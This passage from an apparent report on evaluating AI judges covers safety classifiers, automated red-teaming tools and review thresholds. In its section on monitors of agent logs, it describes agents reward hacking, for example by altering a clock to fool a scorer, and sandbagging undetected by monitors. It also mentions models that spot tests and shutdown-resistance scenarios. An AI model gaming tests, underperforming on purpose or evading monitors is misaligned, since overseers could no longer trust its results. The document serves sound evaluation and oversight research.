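| Llama Guard 3 | 3 | 20 | 94% | 69% |
| Search for refusal phrases | 7 | 27 | 85% | 60% |
| HarmBench classifier | 21 | 6 | 56% | 82% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 35 | 45 | 27% | 22% |

The HarmBench classifier missed 12% of harmful responses in the first study and 44% in this one, so an organisation can't assume that a judge's published error rate will apply to its own deployment. Some of the errors come from differences in definition. For example, 23 of OpenAI Moderation's 35 misses were replies to requests for misinformation, which it has no category for. Others are plain mistakes, such as flagging a refusal because it mentions a bomb. One person made all the human labels, which Wan and colleagues treat as a reference point rather than the truth. GPT-4o, when given written criteria and asked for a yes-or-no answer, agreed most closely with that person, with a kappa of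 0.81.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports the most pessimistic results. It collected human labels for 6,642 responses to adversarial tests, all of which an automatic judge had flagged as harmful. People rated 5,205 of them harmless. On a balanced sample of these responses, four other safety judges did little better than chance. For some kinds of request, these judges agreed almost unanimously but were wrong, so the high accuracy of unanimous verdicts in *AURA-Eval* may not carry over to adversarial tests.

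These figures mostly concern false alarms. The researchers didn't label the responses that the first judge passed, so they couldn't estimate how many failures it missed overall. The judges were also small specialised models rather than current general-purpose ones. The study still shows why flags from an intensive search need checking. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless responses, and 100 independent attempts at the same situation all produce harmless responses, the chance of at least one false alarm is 63%.

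A judge may also miss breaches of rules that are specific to one deployment. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (Alloula, Licini and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 judges and found that they seldom changed their verdicts when the prompt gave a definition of safety that differed from their own. If Harrow's assistant told one applicant that another had been shortlisted, it would break Harrow's rule, but a general safety judge might rate the reply harmless. Harrow should include a few obvious breaches of its own rules among the transcripts and check that the judge flags them.

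### Whether a different judge changes the ranking

In *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, Zhang (2026) wrote 12 versions of a judge's prompt, all with the same definition of harm, and had Claude Sonnet 4.6 use each one to score six models' responses to 400 harmful requests. Claude rated 13.3% of DeepSeek V3's responses harmful under one wording and 37.5% under another.

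The ranking changed less than the rates did. DeepSeek V3 was the least safe model under all 12 wordings, and MiniMax M2 was the safest or tied for safest. Models in between changed places, such as GLM-5, which looked safer than Sonnet 4.6 under some wordings and less safe under others. The average Kendall's tau between two rankings was 0.89, where 1 means the same order and −1 the reverse. When Zhang divided the prompts among three judge models, the average fell to 0.74.

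Most of the variation came from requests for copyrighted text, where the harmful rate varied by 39.6 percentage points. It varied by no more than 5.4 points in any other category. Judges are therefore likely to be less consistent on rules that leave room for interpretation. Zhang had no human labels, so it's not possible to tell from the study which wording was most accurate.

Two judges can rank the same pair of systems in opposite orders. In the study by Wan and colleagues, the HarmBench classifier flagged responses from Llama 2 as harmful more often than those from Llama 3 (4.4% against 1.9%), while OpenAI Moderation did the reverse (3.5% against 7.7%). The human labels and the other six evaluators showed almost no difference between the two models. Only OpenAI Moderation's gap remained statistically significant after a correction for multiple comparisons. In a larger comparison with 25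 models, *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (2025) also found that the gap between two common judges depended on the model and the type of test.

Judges usually agree about large differences between systems but not about small ones. A review that sends the riskiest tenth of systems to human reviewers should use a second judge to rescore those near the cut-off, since they are the most likely to cross it.

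### What a clean result proves

Suppose a system fails in a share p of situations of a certain kind. The chance that it passes n independent probes is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. With 300 probes and no failures, the bound is 1%. If the true failure rate were higher than that, fewer than one in twenty runs of 300 probes would have no failures.

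This assumes that the judge catches every failure. If it catches only a share s, each probe reveals a failure with probability p × s, and the bound becomes 3/(ns). When s is 0.8, the bound for 300 clean probes rises from 1% to 1.25%.

| Clean probes | Judge catches all failures | Judge catches 80% | Judge catches 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 3.75% | 6% |
| 300 | 1% | 1.25% | 2% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 0.375% | 0.6% |
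| 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.125% | 0.2% |

The HarmBench classifier's recall was 88% in one of the studies above and 56% in the other. For 300 clean probes, these figures give bounds of 1.1% and 1.8%. An organisation that doesn't know s for its own material should use a cautious value.

A bound of 1% may still be too high. If 20,000 applicants a year use Harrow's assistant, that bound would allow up to 200 disclosures of someone else's details, or 250 if the judge catches only 80% of failures. To show that the rate is below 1 in 10,000, Harrow would need 30,000 clean probes with a perfect judge, or 37,500 with a judge that catches 80%.

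"Clean" also needs a definition, because a judge that wrongly flags 12% of harmless responses would raise about 36 flags in 300 probes of a faultless system. Someone has to read and dismiss these flags, and mistakenly dismissing a real failure lowers s further.

The probes must also be independent, and generated tests often aren't. With its diversity setting at 0.2, Bloom produces 50 tests by writing ten scenarios and making four variations of each. Gupta and colleagues found that some scenarios trigger a behaviour nearly every time and others almost never, so several versions of one scenario provide less information than the same number of different scenarios. Fifty independent probes would give a bound of about 6%. If the variations added no information, the 50 tests would be equivalent to ten probes, and the exact formula would give a bound of 26%.

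Finally, the bound holds only for situations like those tested. If all 300 probes are in English and a third of Harrow's applicants write in Polish, the assistant could fail in every Polish conversation, a third of the total, even though the test found no failures. The bound describes real use only if the probes are a random sample of it, and Petri's seeds are not. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) warns that Petri's scores are mainly useful for comparing models, because their absolute level depends on a largely arbitrary mix of scenarios.

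### Situations the tests leave out

The model that writes the tests affects what they cover. When Gupta and colleagues generated questions to test for political bias, GPT-5 wrote mostly neutral ones, while Grok 4 wrote more with a Democratic slant than any other model did. The model that conducts the conversations can also affect the scores. In one experiment, the researchers instructed a model to grow steadily more enthusiastic and compared its scores with those of the normal version. The gap was about 6 points with most testing models, but only 1 point with GPT-5.

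Giving the auditor background material can have a similar effect. Slater and colleagues tested coding agents for reward hacking, defined here as using unintended workarounds to complete impossible tasks. When the auditor could read transcripts of the same agent on a related benchmark, the average score in one pairing of auditor and agent rose from 1.7 to 6.1 on a 10-point scale. Most of the increase remained when the auditor received only the benchmark's abstract. Giving the auditor a real codebase lowered scores in two pairings, from 4.8 to 1.3 and from 3.9 to 1.8. A low score can therefore mean that the auditor set up a weak test. Neither the benchmark material nor the codebase had a consistent effect on sycophancy or on compliance with harmful instructions.

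Some tests may not run. In the same study, safeguards blocked GPT-5.6 Sol from acting as auditor in many tests of harmful compliance, and Claude Sonnet 5 refused to judge so often that the researchers replaced it. A reviewer should check how many planned tests finished, because the blocked ones may concern the most serious harms.

Invented environments also leave out the deployment's real tools and permissions. If a wrong setting in Harrow's database gave the assistant access to every applicant's file, a test in which the auditor invents the database's replies couldn't reveal it. To find it, Harrow would have to test a copy of the real system, with the same instructions and access rights, on made-up applicants.

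Gupta and colleagues advise against using Bloom where the judge would have to check that code works or that an agent completed a task. Bloom also can't guarantee that two tests differ by exactly one word, so ordinary software would be more reliable for Harrow's paired CVs.

People who know the deployment can fill some of these gaps by writing seeds themselves. Harrow's recruiters know what applicants ask and which languages they use, and past complaints would supply more cases. Seeds from several models would also help, since a model may overlook the same problems as the system it tests.

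### Tests that the system can recognise

A system that can tell a test from real use may behave better during the test. *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources* (Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger, 2026) measured how easily a model could tell the difference. A judge model read one transcript of a Petri test and one of real use, then chose which was real. If it could not tell them apart, it would choose the test half the time. It chose the test in 4.6% of comparisons, and in 32.8% when the auditor could copy real system instructions, tool definitions and code.

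Making the tests more realistic didn't significantly change how often Claude Sonnet 4.5 cheated on coding tasks. This is mildly reassuring about the older, less realistic tests, but it covers only one model and one behaviour, and even the improved tests were fairly easy to spot. Some scenarios look artificial even when the materials around them are real. In a test of whether a model would resist being shut down, adding real materials alone left the figure near zero. Rewriting the scenario raised it to 15%, and doing both raised it to 19.3%.

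For Petri 2.0, Anthropic rewrote seeds and added a filter that makes the auditor revise implausible messages. Together, these changes produced a median 47.3% drop in how often Claude models said they were in a test. But the more realistic scenarios also buried the opportunity to misbehave among routine material, and some models never noticed it. Those models could score well without facing the situation being tested, so a reviewer should check the transcript to confirm that it arose.

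Petri's third version has an add-on called Dish, which can test a model with its real instructions and the software that normally surrounds it. A company reviewing its own deployment already has both, while outside researchers have to imitate them.

### Speed and breadth compared with human testers

Automated testing covers far more situations than people could in the same time. Anthropic's first Petri study tested 14 models on 111 scenarios, and the company says testing a new hypothesis takes "only minutes of hands-on effort". The second version ran 181 scenarios with each of two auditors, producing 362 transcripts per model, and three judges scored each transcript.

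Gupta and colleagues used Bloom to design and generate tests for four behaviours in a few days. They ran three sets of 100 conversations for each behaviour on each of 16 models, or 19,200 in all. If a person needed ten minutes to hold and score each conversation, the same work would take 3,200 hours. An organisation can also repeat an automated test whenever the vendor updates the system, which it could rarely afford to do with human testers.

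None of these publications compares the tools with human testers on the same system, so the evidence that the tools are faster is much stronger than any evidence that they find more failures. People may still find problems that the tools did not test for. Harrow could run several hundred generated conversations overnight, then have two recruiters spend a morning trying the assistant in Dutch and Polish and reading the highest-scoring transcripts.

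## Where to set the threshold for human review

An organisation has to decide who looks at each file next, based on the judgements made in classifying the use, reading its documentation and testing it. If the reviewing model scores each file's risk, for example from 0 to 100, that decision depends on the threshold at which files go to a person.

With a lower threshold, reviewers see more of the dangerous deployments but also more of the harmless ones. Harmless deployments are usually far more common, so even a model with a low false-positive rate can fill the review queue with them.

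### A batch of 10,000 deployments

Suppose an organisation screens 10,000 proposed deployments, of which 200 (2%) are dangerous. Its reviewing model flags 80% of the dangerous deployments and 5% of the others.

| | Flagged | Cleared | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | 160 | 40 | 200 |
| Harmless | 490 | 9,310 | 9,800 |
| Total | 650 | 9,350 | 10,000 |

The model catches 160 dangerous deployments, misses 40 and raises 490 false alarms. Its precision is 160 out of 650, or about 25%, so roughly three of every four files sent for human review are harmless.

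At half an hour per file, reviewers still spend only 325 hours instead of 5,000, and they find a dangerous deployment in one of every four files instead of one of every fifty. But the organisation lets 40 dangerous deployments through.

The result is much worse if dangerous deployments are rarer. With the same model and a base rate of 0.2%, only 20 of the 10,000 are dangerous.

| Base rate | Caught | Missed | False alarms | Precision |
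|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 160 | 40 | 490 | 25% |
| 0.2% | 16 | 4 | 499 | 3% |

Reviewers now read 515 files to find 16 dangerous ones, or about one in 32. Their workload has fallen by 20%, but they find 90% fewer dangerous deployments.

A model with better recall would miss fewer cases, but it would not shorten the review queue. Recall can improve quickly. *Verifying the Verifiers* (Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott, 2026) reports that, on the related task of detecting errors in policy research papers, the share of errors caught by the best models rose from about 30% to 99% in the eighteen months to July 2026. If the reviewing model in the example had 99% recall at 2% prevalence, it would miss only 2 dangerous deployments, but precision would rise only from 25% to 29% because the 490 false alarms would remain. Precision would rise to 62% if the false-positive rate fell from 5% to 1%, even with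 recall still at 80%.

### Moving the threshold

An organisation usually can't improve both recall and the false-positive rate just by moving the threshold. The next table shows three thresholds for the same invented model and the same 200 dangerous deployments.

| Threshold | Recall | False-positive rate | Caught | Missed | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 56% | 1% | 112 | 88 | 98 | 53% |
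| 60 | 80% | 5% | 160 | 40 | 490 | 25% |
| 40 | 95% | 20% | 190 | 10 | 1,960 | 9% |

Lowering the threshold catches more dangerous deployments, but each additional catch comes with more false alarms. Going from 80 to 60 catches 48 more dangerous deployments and adds 392 false alarms, or about 8 per catch. Going from 60 to 40 catches another 30 and adds 1,470 false alarms, or 49 per catch.

Many organisations will start from the number of files their staff can read. If the compliance team has 325 hours, it can read 650 files, and the threshold has to be 60. This is practical, but it implicitly puts a price on missed cases. By stopping at 60, the organisation chooses not to read another 49 harmless files to find one more dangerous deployment. If a false alarm costs €50 of an officer's time, the organisation is valuing a missed deployment at less than €2,450. For a tool that wrongly dismisses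 staff or denies people credit, that is probably too low.

### A rule based on costs

The organisation can instead decide what each kind of mistake costs and work out the threshold from that. Let p be the probability that a particular deployment is dangerous. If the model escalates the file, the expected cost is (1 − p) × C(false alarm), because the effort is wasted only if the deployment is harmless. If the model clears the file, the expected cost is p × C(miss). Escalation is cheaper when

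p > C(false alarm) / (C(false alarm) + C(miss))

If a false alarm costs €50 and a miss costs €1,000, the organisation should escalate any file with a probability of danger above 50/1,050, or 4.8%. If a miss costs €5,000, the cut-off falls to 1%. The table shows the total cost of mistakes at each of the three thresholds.

| Threshold | Total cost if a miss costs €1,000 | Total cost if a miss costs €5,000 |
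|---|---|---|
| 80 | €92,900 | €444,900 |
| 60 | €64,500 | €224,500 |
| 40 | €108,000 | €148,000 |

The best threshold is 60 in the first case and 40 in the second. This agrees with the rule, because 2% of files scoring between 40 and 60 are dangerous (30 of 1,500), a share below the first case's cut-off and above the second's.

A precision of 9% may be acceptable when a miss would do serious harm, as long as the least suspicious files in the queue are still worth reading. Thresholds can also differ between deployments, since a mistake about a meeting-notes tool usually does less harm than a mistake about a tool that dispatches ambulances.

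The rule assumes that reviewers recognise every dangerous file they read. If they recognise only half, escalating a dangerous file is worth half as much, and the cut-off for a €5,000 miss rises from 1% to about 2%. The costs are also hard to estimate. A false alarm delays a harmless project and takes up an officer's time, and some harms from a miss, such as a wrongful arrest, have no agreed price. An organisation can at least test whether its preferred threshold changes between low and high estimates of these costs.

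To find out what share of files with a given risk score are dangerous, someone has to label a sample of files with similar scores, because a score of 60 doesn't mean that 60% are dangerous. The share also depends on how common dangerous deployments are in the batch. In the batch with 200 dangerous deployments, 11% of files scoring between 60 and 80 are dangerous. With the same model and only 20 dangerous deployments, about 1.2% are. If a miss costs €1,000, those files are worth reading in the first batch but not in the second, so a threshold copied from another organisation may be wrong.

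### Tests of monitors on agent logs

Nobody seems to have published a test of these trade-offs on real intake forms. The closest evidence comes from logs of AI agents, which record what an agent did during a task and often the reasoning it wrote. These logs are more like transcripts from automated red teaming than like a manager's description of a proposed tool.

METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI models, released a dataset of 10,919 logs called MALT, short for Manually-reviewed Agentic Labeled Transcripts. The agents were working on software and research tasks. MALT was built to test monitors, which are language models that read logs and look for two main kinds of misbehaviour:

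- Reward hacking, or exploiting a task in an unintended way, accounts for 103 examples, all of which arose without prompting. In one, an agent had to speed up the training of a model and instead submitted the untrained original.
- Sandbagging means deliberately doing badly. METR found no severe natural examples, so it instructed Claude 3.7 Sonnet to sabotage tasks, refuse them or give up, and had another model delete references to those instructions from the logs. MALT has 1,505 of these prompted runs.

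Each monitor read a log in sections and gave it a score from 0 to 10 with a reason. METR estimated that its staff could handle a false-positive rate of around 5% during an evaluation. At that rate, the best monitors caught 87% of the reward hacking and 78% of the sandbagging. The sandbagging figure is close to the recall in the example batch of 10,000, so the example is fairly realistic for the best monitors of 2025.

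Because the recall figure is based on about 100 examples of reward hacking, the true recall could easily be six or seven percentage points higher or lower. METR also compared logs of misbehaviour with entirely harmless ones, which are easier to tell apart than different kinds of misbehaviour. Its staff had searched for suspicious runs, so the share of bad logs in MALT isn't an estimate of how often agents misbehave.

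Lowering the threshold would not have caught some of the misses. One agent, asked to make a program run faster, altered the clock so that the scoring program would measure a thousandth of the actual time. The monitor, o4-mini, gave the log a 0 and wrote that the agent had not tampered with timers. An organisation could have caught this run only by reading every log. The monitors also rarely gave scores in the middle of the scale. If nearly every file scores 0 or 10, moving the threshold from 7 to 3 changes little, and the organisation can't choose the trade-off it wants.

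A year later, Hall and Thompson (2026) repeated the test in *How reliably can AI audit AI?* with two of METR's original monitors (GPT-5 and GPT-5 nano) and three newer models (GPT-6 Astra, Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.8 Flash). At a 5% false-positive rate, the strongest monitor caught nearly all the reward hacking and around 80% of the sandbagging.

It isn't clear how much of the gain on reward hacking comes from better models. OpenTools' news summary *AI Auditors Catch Agent Misbehavior But Flood Reviewers With False Alarms* reports that GPT-5 caught 98%. GPT-5 was also METR's best monitor, so if the summary is right, chance or differences in how the two teams ran the test must explain part of the gain.

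The result on sandbagging barely changed, possibly because the evidence isn't always in the log. An agent that pretends to be less capable may produce the same output as one that really is less capable. METR found that monitors did noticeably worse on sandbagging when they couldn't see the agent's reasoning, which a vendor may not share with a customer. Even when monitors can see the reasoning, a system that tries to hide could be harder to catch than METR's examples, which are often obvious. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra could sandbag without detection in tests that pushed it to evade monitoring.

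Two other models, Fable 5 and Opus 5, refused to label the logs. Hall and Thompson think a different prompt might have gotten labels from them, but kept METR's wording so that the results would be comparable. A working triage system needs a separate rule for refusals. If the software treats a missing score as zero, it will clear the file, so it is safer to send every refused file to a person or another model.

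Hall and Thompson added a second dataset of risky behaviour by agents working for real users. Real use matters because the number of false alarms per catch depends on how common misbehaviour is outside a curated collection. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) reports that severe cases of evading monitoring and of overstating success each occurred in around 2% of 8,600 real sessions with coding agents. At that rate, a monitor with 80% recall and a 5% false-positive rate would raise about three false alarms for each real case it caught.

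Hall and Thompson conclude that the models they tested can't feasibly catch nearly every instance of bad behaviour, because false alarms increase as the auditor tries to catch more. They consider the same models extremely useful for estimating how common a problem is. A regulator may want to know, for example, how many of a sector's 10,000 deployments are dangerous before it decides whether to hire more inspectors.

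### Estimating how common a problem is

The model can catch a dangerous deployment only if it classifies that deployment correctly. It can misclassify many deployments and still be used to estimate how many are dangerous, as long as someone knows how often it makes each kind of mistake and can correct for it.

The raw share of flagged files is a poor estimate. In the batch of 10,000, the model flags 6.5%, although only 2% are dangerous. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives the correction from the two ways in which a flag can arise:

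flagged rate = recall × true rate + false-positive rate × (1 − true rate)

Solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (flagged rate − false-positive rate) / (recall − false-positive rate)

In the example, this is (6.5% − 5%) / (80% − 5%), or 1.5/75, which is 2%. In the batch with fewer dangerous deployments, the model flags 5.15%, and the formula gives 0.15/75, or 0.2%. Both answers are correct, but the formula can't identify which cleared files are dangerous.

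Epidemiologists have used this formula, the Rogan–Gladen estimator, since 1978 to estimate a disease's prevalence from the results of an imperfect test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies it to model judges. People first label a calibration set, a sample of cases used to measure the judge's recall and false-positive rate. The paper also gives a confidence interval, which is important because those two rates are estimates.

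A small error in the assumed false-positive rate can badly distort an estimate of how common a rare problem is. Suppose the organisation assumes a rate of 5% when it is really 5.5%. In the batch where 0.2% of deployments are dangerous, the model would flag about 5.65%, and the formula would give an estimate of 0.87%, more than four times the true figure. If the rate were really 4.5%, the formula would give about −0.5%, which is impossible.

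MALT, for example, contains 1,014 logs that people reviewed and found harmless, which is enough to measure a 5% false-positive rate to within about 1.3 percentage points. In the batch with a 2% base rate, that error alone would make the estimated share of dangerous files uncertain by about 1.8 points in either direction, almost as much as the 2% itself. Having people read 1,000 random files and count the dangerous ones would be more accurate, measuring the share to within about 0.9 points.

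So Hall and Thompson's conclusion holds best for problems that are fairly common. If 20% of deployments lacked an appeals process, the same uncertainty about the false-positive rate would shift the estimate by only about 1.4 points. The method also works well for measuring changes over time, because error in the assumed false-positive rate mostly cancels out. If the flagged rate rises from 6.5% to 8% and the model's error rates have stayed the same, the true rate has risen by 1.5/75, or 2 percentage points.

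But the error rates can differ between groups, and Fiedler (2026) studied what happens when they do in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*. The key quantity is the bottom of the fraction, recall minus the false-positive rate, which statisticians call Youden's J. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that guesses. As J shrinks, dividing by it magnifies every error in the calculation.

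J can vary widely with the material. Fiedler had language models judge whether two other models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, had answered exam questions correctly. On biology questions, the judge Mistral Large had a J of 0.09 for Gemma's answers and 0.38 for Qwen's. For these questions, a correction that used one set of error rates for both models led to a confident but wrong conclusion about which was more accurate. On mathematics questions, the other judge, Gemma 4 31B, had nearly the same J for both models, at 0.64 and 0.67.

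The same could happen to a regulator comparing two sectors. Suppose 2% of recruitment tools and 1% of credit tools are dangerous. The model's recall is 80% in both sectors, but its false-positive rate is 5% for recruitment and 8% for credit, perhaps because credit files contain more alarming vocabulary. The model would flag 8.7% of the credit tools. If the regulator applied the recruitment error rates to that figure, it would estimate that 5% of credit tools are dangerous and send its inspectors to the safer sector.

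A shared correction can make a comparison more biased than the raw flags would. This happened in one of Fiedler's simulations, where J was 0.3 for one model and 0.6 for the other. Fiedler therefore recommends measuring J separately for each group before reusing a calibration, which requires some of the labelling that reuse was meant to avoid.

Another method, PPI++, was more stable in these simulations. It takes the share of dangerous cases that people find in a random sample, then adjusts it by comparing how often the model flags files in that sample and in the whole batch. Suppose people read 500 of the 10,000 files and find 12 dangerous ones, or 2.4%. The model flagged 7.2% of those 500 but only 6.5% of the whole batch, so the sample was probably a little riskier than average. PPI++ therefore subtracts a fraction of the 0.7-point difference. A suitable fraction here is about 0.24, which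 lowers the estimate to 2.2%. When danger is this rare, the adjustment makes the estimate only slightly more precise, but a poor reviewing model distorts the estimate less because it depends mostly on the human labels.

### Escalating the cases a model is unsure about

With a risk threshold, people review the files that look dangerous. An organisation can also escalate files that the reviewing model rates with low confidence, whether it rates them dangerous or harmless. If a model rates two CV tools as harmless, but one form clearly describes only file format conversion and the other includes an ambiguous sentence about ranking, the second file deserves another look.

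Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, developed a way to set such a threshold with a statistical guarantee. They tested it on judges that compare two summaries or two chatbot answers, so the evidence for triage is indirect. Applied to risk tiers, the method would work like this:

1. People label about 500 files drawn at random from the kind that the model will review.
2. The model labels the same files and gives its confidence in each label.
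3. The organisation chooses how much disagreement with people it will tolerate, such as 10%, and how sure it wants to be of staying within that limit, such as 90%.
4. A program starts with a very strict threshold, such as a confidence of 0.999, and keeps only the labels that reach it. From the number of disagreements among them, it calculates an upper bound on the true disagreement rate.
5. The program lowers the threshold step by step and stops before the upper bound exceeds the limit.
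6. For new files, the organisation accepts labels above the final threshold and escalates the rest.

The upper bound in step 4 allows for luck. Suppose that at one threshold the model keeps 300 labels, and people disagree with 20 of them, or 6.7%. The upper bound is about 9%, so the program can continue. At the next threshold, the model keeps 350 labels, and people disagree with 30 of them, or 8.6%. That rate looks acceptable, but the upper bound is about 11%, so the program returns to the previous threshold.

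Without this allowance, the method is unreliable. When Jung and colleagues set the threshold from the observed disagreement alone, GPT-4 reached the target of 85% agreement on new chatbot comparisons in only 54% of 1,000 random splits of the data. Accepting every answer for which GPT-4's stated confidence was at least 85% met the target in 0.1% of splits. The full method met it in 91%, consistent with its 90% assurance level.

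The stated confidence failed because the judges were overconfident. On one dataset, GPT-4's confidence differed from its actual agreement with people by about 22 percentage points on average. Jung and colleagues reduced the gap to under 10 points by prompting the model up to five times, each time with examples of a different person's judgements, and averaging the results. Confidence fell when the simulated people disagreed. The method also produces more of the intermediate scores that METR's monitors lacked.

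Files that a cheap model can't settle can go to a stronger model before they reach a person. In the chatbot test, the two cheaper models, Mistral 7B and GPT-3.5, made more than four fifths of the accepted judgements, but the full chain still left 37% of cases without an accepted answer. A person would have to read those cases, which tend to be hard for people too. Human annotators agreed with each other less on them (82%) than on the cases the models decided (90%). All these models are now old, and current ones would probably decide more cases at the same level of agreement.

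The guarantee covers agreement with people on the labels that the organisation accepts, but not recall. A model that labelled all 10,000 deployments harmless would match people's labels on 98% of them, so it could satisfy a guarantee of 95% agreement while clearing all 200 dangerous ones.

To control misses, an organisation could run the same kind of test on dangerous files only and limit the share that the model clears. If the model cleared 10 of 100 known dangerous files, the organisation could be 90% sure that the true miss rate was below about 15%. But if 2% of files were dangerous, people would have to read about 5,000 random files to find 100 dangerous ones, and if 0.2% were dangerous, about 50,000. In practice the organisation would need to draw on past incidents or pool cases with others. The guarantee would then apply only to deployments like those it used in the test.

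The proof also assumes that new cases come from the same distribution as the calibration set. Jung and colleagues tested a mild departure from this assumption by calibrating on answers from some chatbots and testing on answers from others. The method still met its target more than 90% of the time, although it left slightly more cases undecided. That is encouraging for an organisation that receives similar tools from new vendors, but the questions in both sets came from the same website.

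A large enough change in the mix of files can break the guarantee even if the reviewing model stays the same. Suppose that, among the labels it is confident enough to keep, the model agrees with people on 95% of ordinary software tools but only 60% of autonomous agents. If 2% of the kept files in the calibration set concern agents, overall agreement is about 94%, above a 90% target. If agents make up 30% of the kept files a year later, agreement falls to about 85%. The model's confidence scores don't reveal this drop, because the model is confident about all of these files.

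New laws can make a threshold unreliable, since a label that was correct in July may be wrong after an amendment. Vendors can do the same by learning which phrases lead the model to label a file "harmless" with high confidence. An organisation can limit the damage by sending every unfamiliar kind of file to a person, whatever the model's confidence, until it has enough human labels to set a new threshold.

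## What content moderation shows about automated triage

Social media platforms run the largest working systems in which machines sort cases for people to review. According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025), users of Facebook and Instagram produced hundreds of billions of pieces of content in that quarter, and the company removed less than 1% of it. Moderation is only indirect evidence about reviewing AI deployments, but platforms publish error rates and appeal results from real use, which nobody seems to have done for AI review.

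### Automatic removal, a human queue, or nothing

A moderation system can immediately remove a post that it rates as nearly certain to break a rule. It sends less certain cases to a queue for human reviewers and leaves other posts up, usually without anyone looking at them. Facebook's *How We Review Content* (2020) described the split between near-certain cases and cases for people. The system can also close complaints. Meta (2024) explains that when a user reports a post, its technology may decide automatically to take no action.

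Meta orders the queue of posts for human review by severity (how much harm a post could do), virality (how fast it is spreading) and the likelihood that it breaks a rule. Suppose one post is 90% likely to be a mild insult and has 200 readers, while another is 30% likely to be a call to violence and gains thousands of readers an hour. A queue ordered by likelihood alone would put the insult first. Before Meta adopted this order, its reviewers mostly read posts that users had reported and spent too much time on ones that were harmless or nearly harmless.

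The same order makes sense for AI deployments. Reviewers can check a CV tool that may be ranking 20,000 applicants a year before a meeting-notes tool that almost certainly lacks a required document.

Platforms are also shifting more cases from human reviewers to AI. Meta has replaced about half of its human moderation on Facebook and Instagram with AI and aims to exceed 90% by late 2026, according to the OECD's *Meta Replaces Human Content Moderators with AI, Raising Rights Concerns* (2026).

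### From trained classifiers to written policies

For years, most automated moderation relied on classifiers, models trained on large numbers of labelled posts. A classifier scores each new post based on examples of how people applied the policy, but it never receives the policy itself.

A platform can give a language model the policy each time the model makes a decision. In *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (2025), the prompt consists of an instruction, the policy and the post. The model returns a label, a probability and its reasoning, and the platform compares the probability with a threshold. *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation* (2026) describes some newer systems that also give the model earlier decisions as examples.

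OpenAI's *Using GPT-4 for content moderation* (2023) was an early account of this approach. Policy experts wrote a guideline and labelled a small set of examples. GPT-4 then labelled the same examples without seeing the experts' answers. Where the labels differed, the experts asked GPT-4 to explain its labels, looked for ambiguity in the guideline, rewrote it and tried again. OpenAI said this cut the time needed to develop a policy from months to hours. According to Semafor's *Can ChatGPT become a content moderator*, GPT-4 still did worse than experienced moderators, though better than people with light training.

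In October 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, two open-weight models that apply whatever policy a developer supplies. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) compares them with other models, including Safety Reasoner, which the company uses internally. The first column of results shows the share of texts that a model labeled correctly under all of several policies at once. The other two columns show F1 scores on public datasets.

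| Model | Right under all policies | OpenAI's 2022 moderation set | ToxicChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety Reasoner | 52.2% | 82.8% | 81.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3% | 82.9% | 79.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 43.6% | 82.9% | 79.9% |
| GPT-5 (thinking) | 43.2% | 79.8% | 81.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 32.5% | 80.4% | 76.7% |

The first column looks worse than it is, because small errors add up across several policies, just as they do across the questions in a decision tree. OpenAI doesn't say how many policies there were, so readers can't work out the error rate for a single policy.

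Trained classifiers remain useful even when a model can reason from a written policy. OpenAI found that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labels can beat gpt-oss-safeguard on complex risks. Reasoning through a policy is also slow and takes a lot of compute, so the company uses small classifiers to choose which content its stronger model, Safety Reasoner, examines. If a classifier misses a harmful post, Safety Reasoner never receives it and can't correct the mistake.

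Newer models may be better. In one test by Meta, the latest language models detected accounts impersonating celebrities better than both its existing automation and its human reviewers. The test covered only one kind of violation, and Meta gave no figures.

### What a change of policy involves

When the rules change, a platform with a trained classifier has to rewrite its guidelines, relabel old examples, retrain the model and test it again. This typically takes weeks, according to *Summarize, Judge, Refine* (2026). The paper proposes using one model to describe each post in words and a second to apply the policy to that description, so a policy change affects only the second model.

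When a policy changes, a platform whose model receives the policy in its prompt only has to edit the text, at least in principle, but it still needs new labels for its test cases. In *Case as Judge*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2026) built a dataset of 50,000 posts from the Chinese platform Xiaohongshu that concern hostility between men and women. A policy change altered the correct label for 10,000 of them. A model that ignored the change could therefore still score 80% under the new policy while getting every affected post wrong. If the platform didn't update its labels, a model that applied the new policy perfectly would also score only 80%. Testers should report results separately for the cases that the change affects.

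Lu and colleagues' own system stores the policy in a library of 40,000 labelled precedents rather than in the model. For each new post, it finds the 16 most similar precedents. Each one that is similar enough counts as a vote for its current label, and if none is, the post goes to a person. In the best categories, precision reached 86.8% and recall 90.1%. Changing the policy requires no retraining, but someone must still decide which precedents to relabel. The system also uses labelled posts to set a similarity threshold for each precedent, so those thresholds may need to change too.

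A model may also keep applying rules that are no longer in its prompt. *LPG* (2026) tested this by taking posts that broke a rule and deleting that rule from the policy, so that the right answer became "safe". Qwen3-4B, a small general model, gave that answer in 64% of cases, or 82% when it could reason first. DynaGuard-8B, which was trained for moderation, gave it in only 36%, although it was the most accurate of the three set-ups under the original policy. It had apparently learned what usually counts as a violation and relied less on the policy's text. Both models are small, and the results have to be read alongside ordinary accuracy, because a model that always answered "safe" would pass this test.

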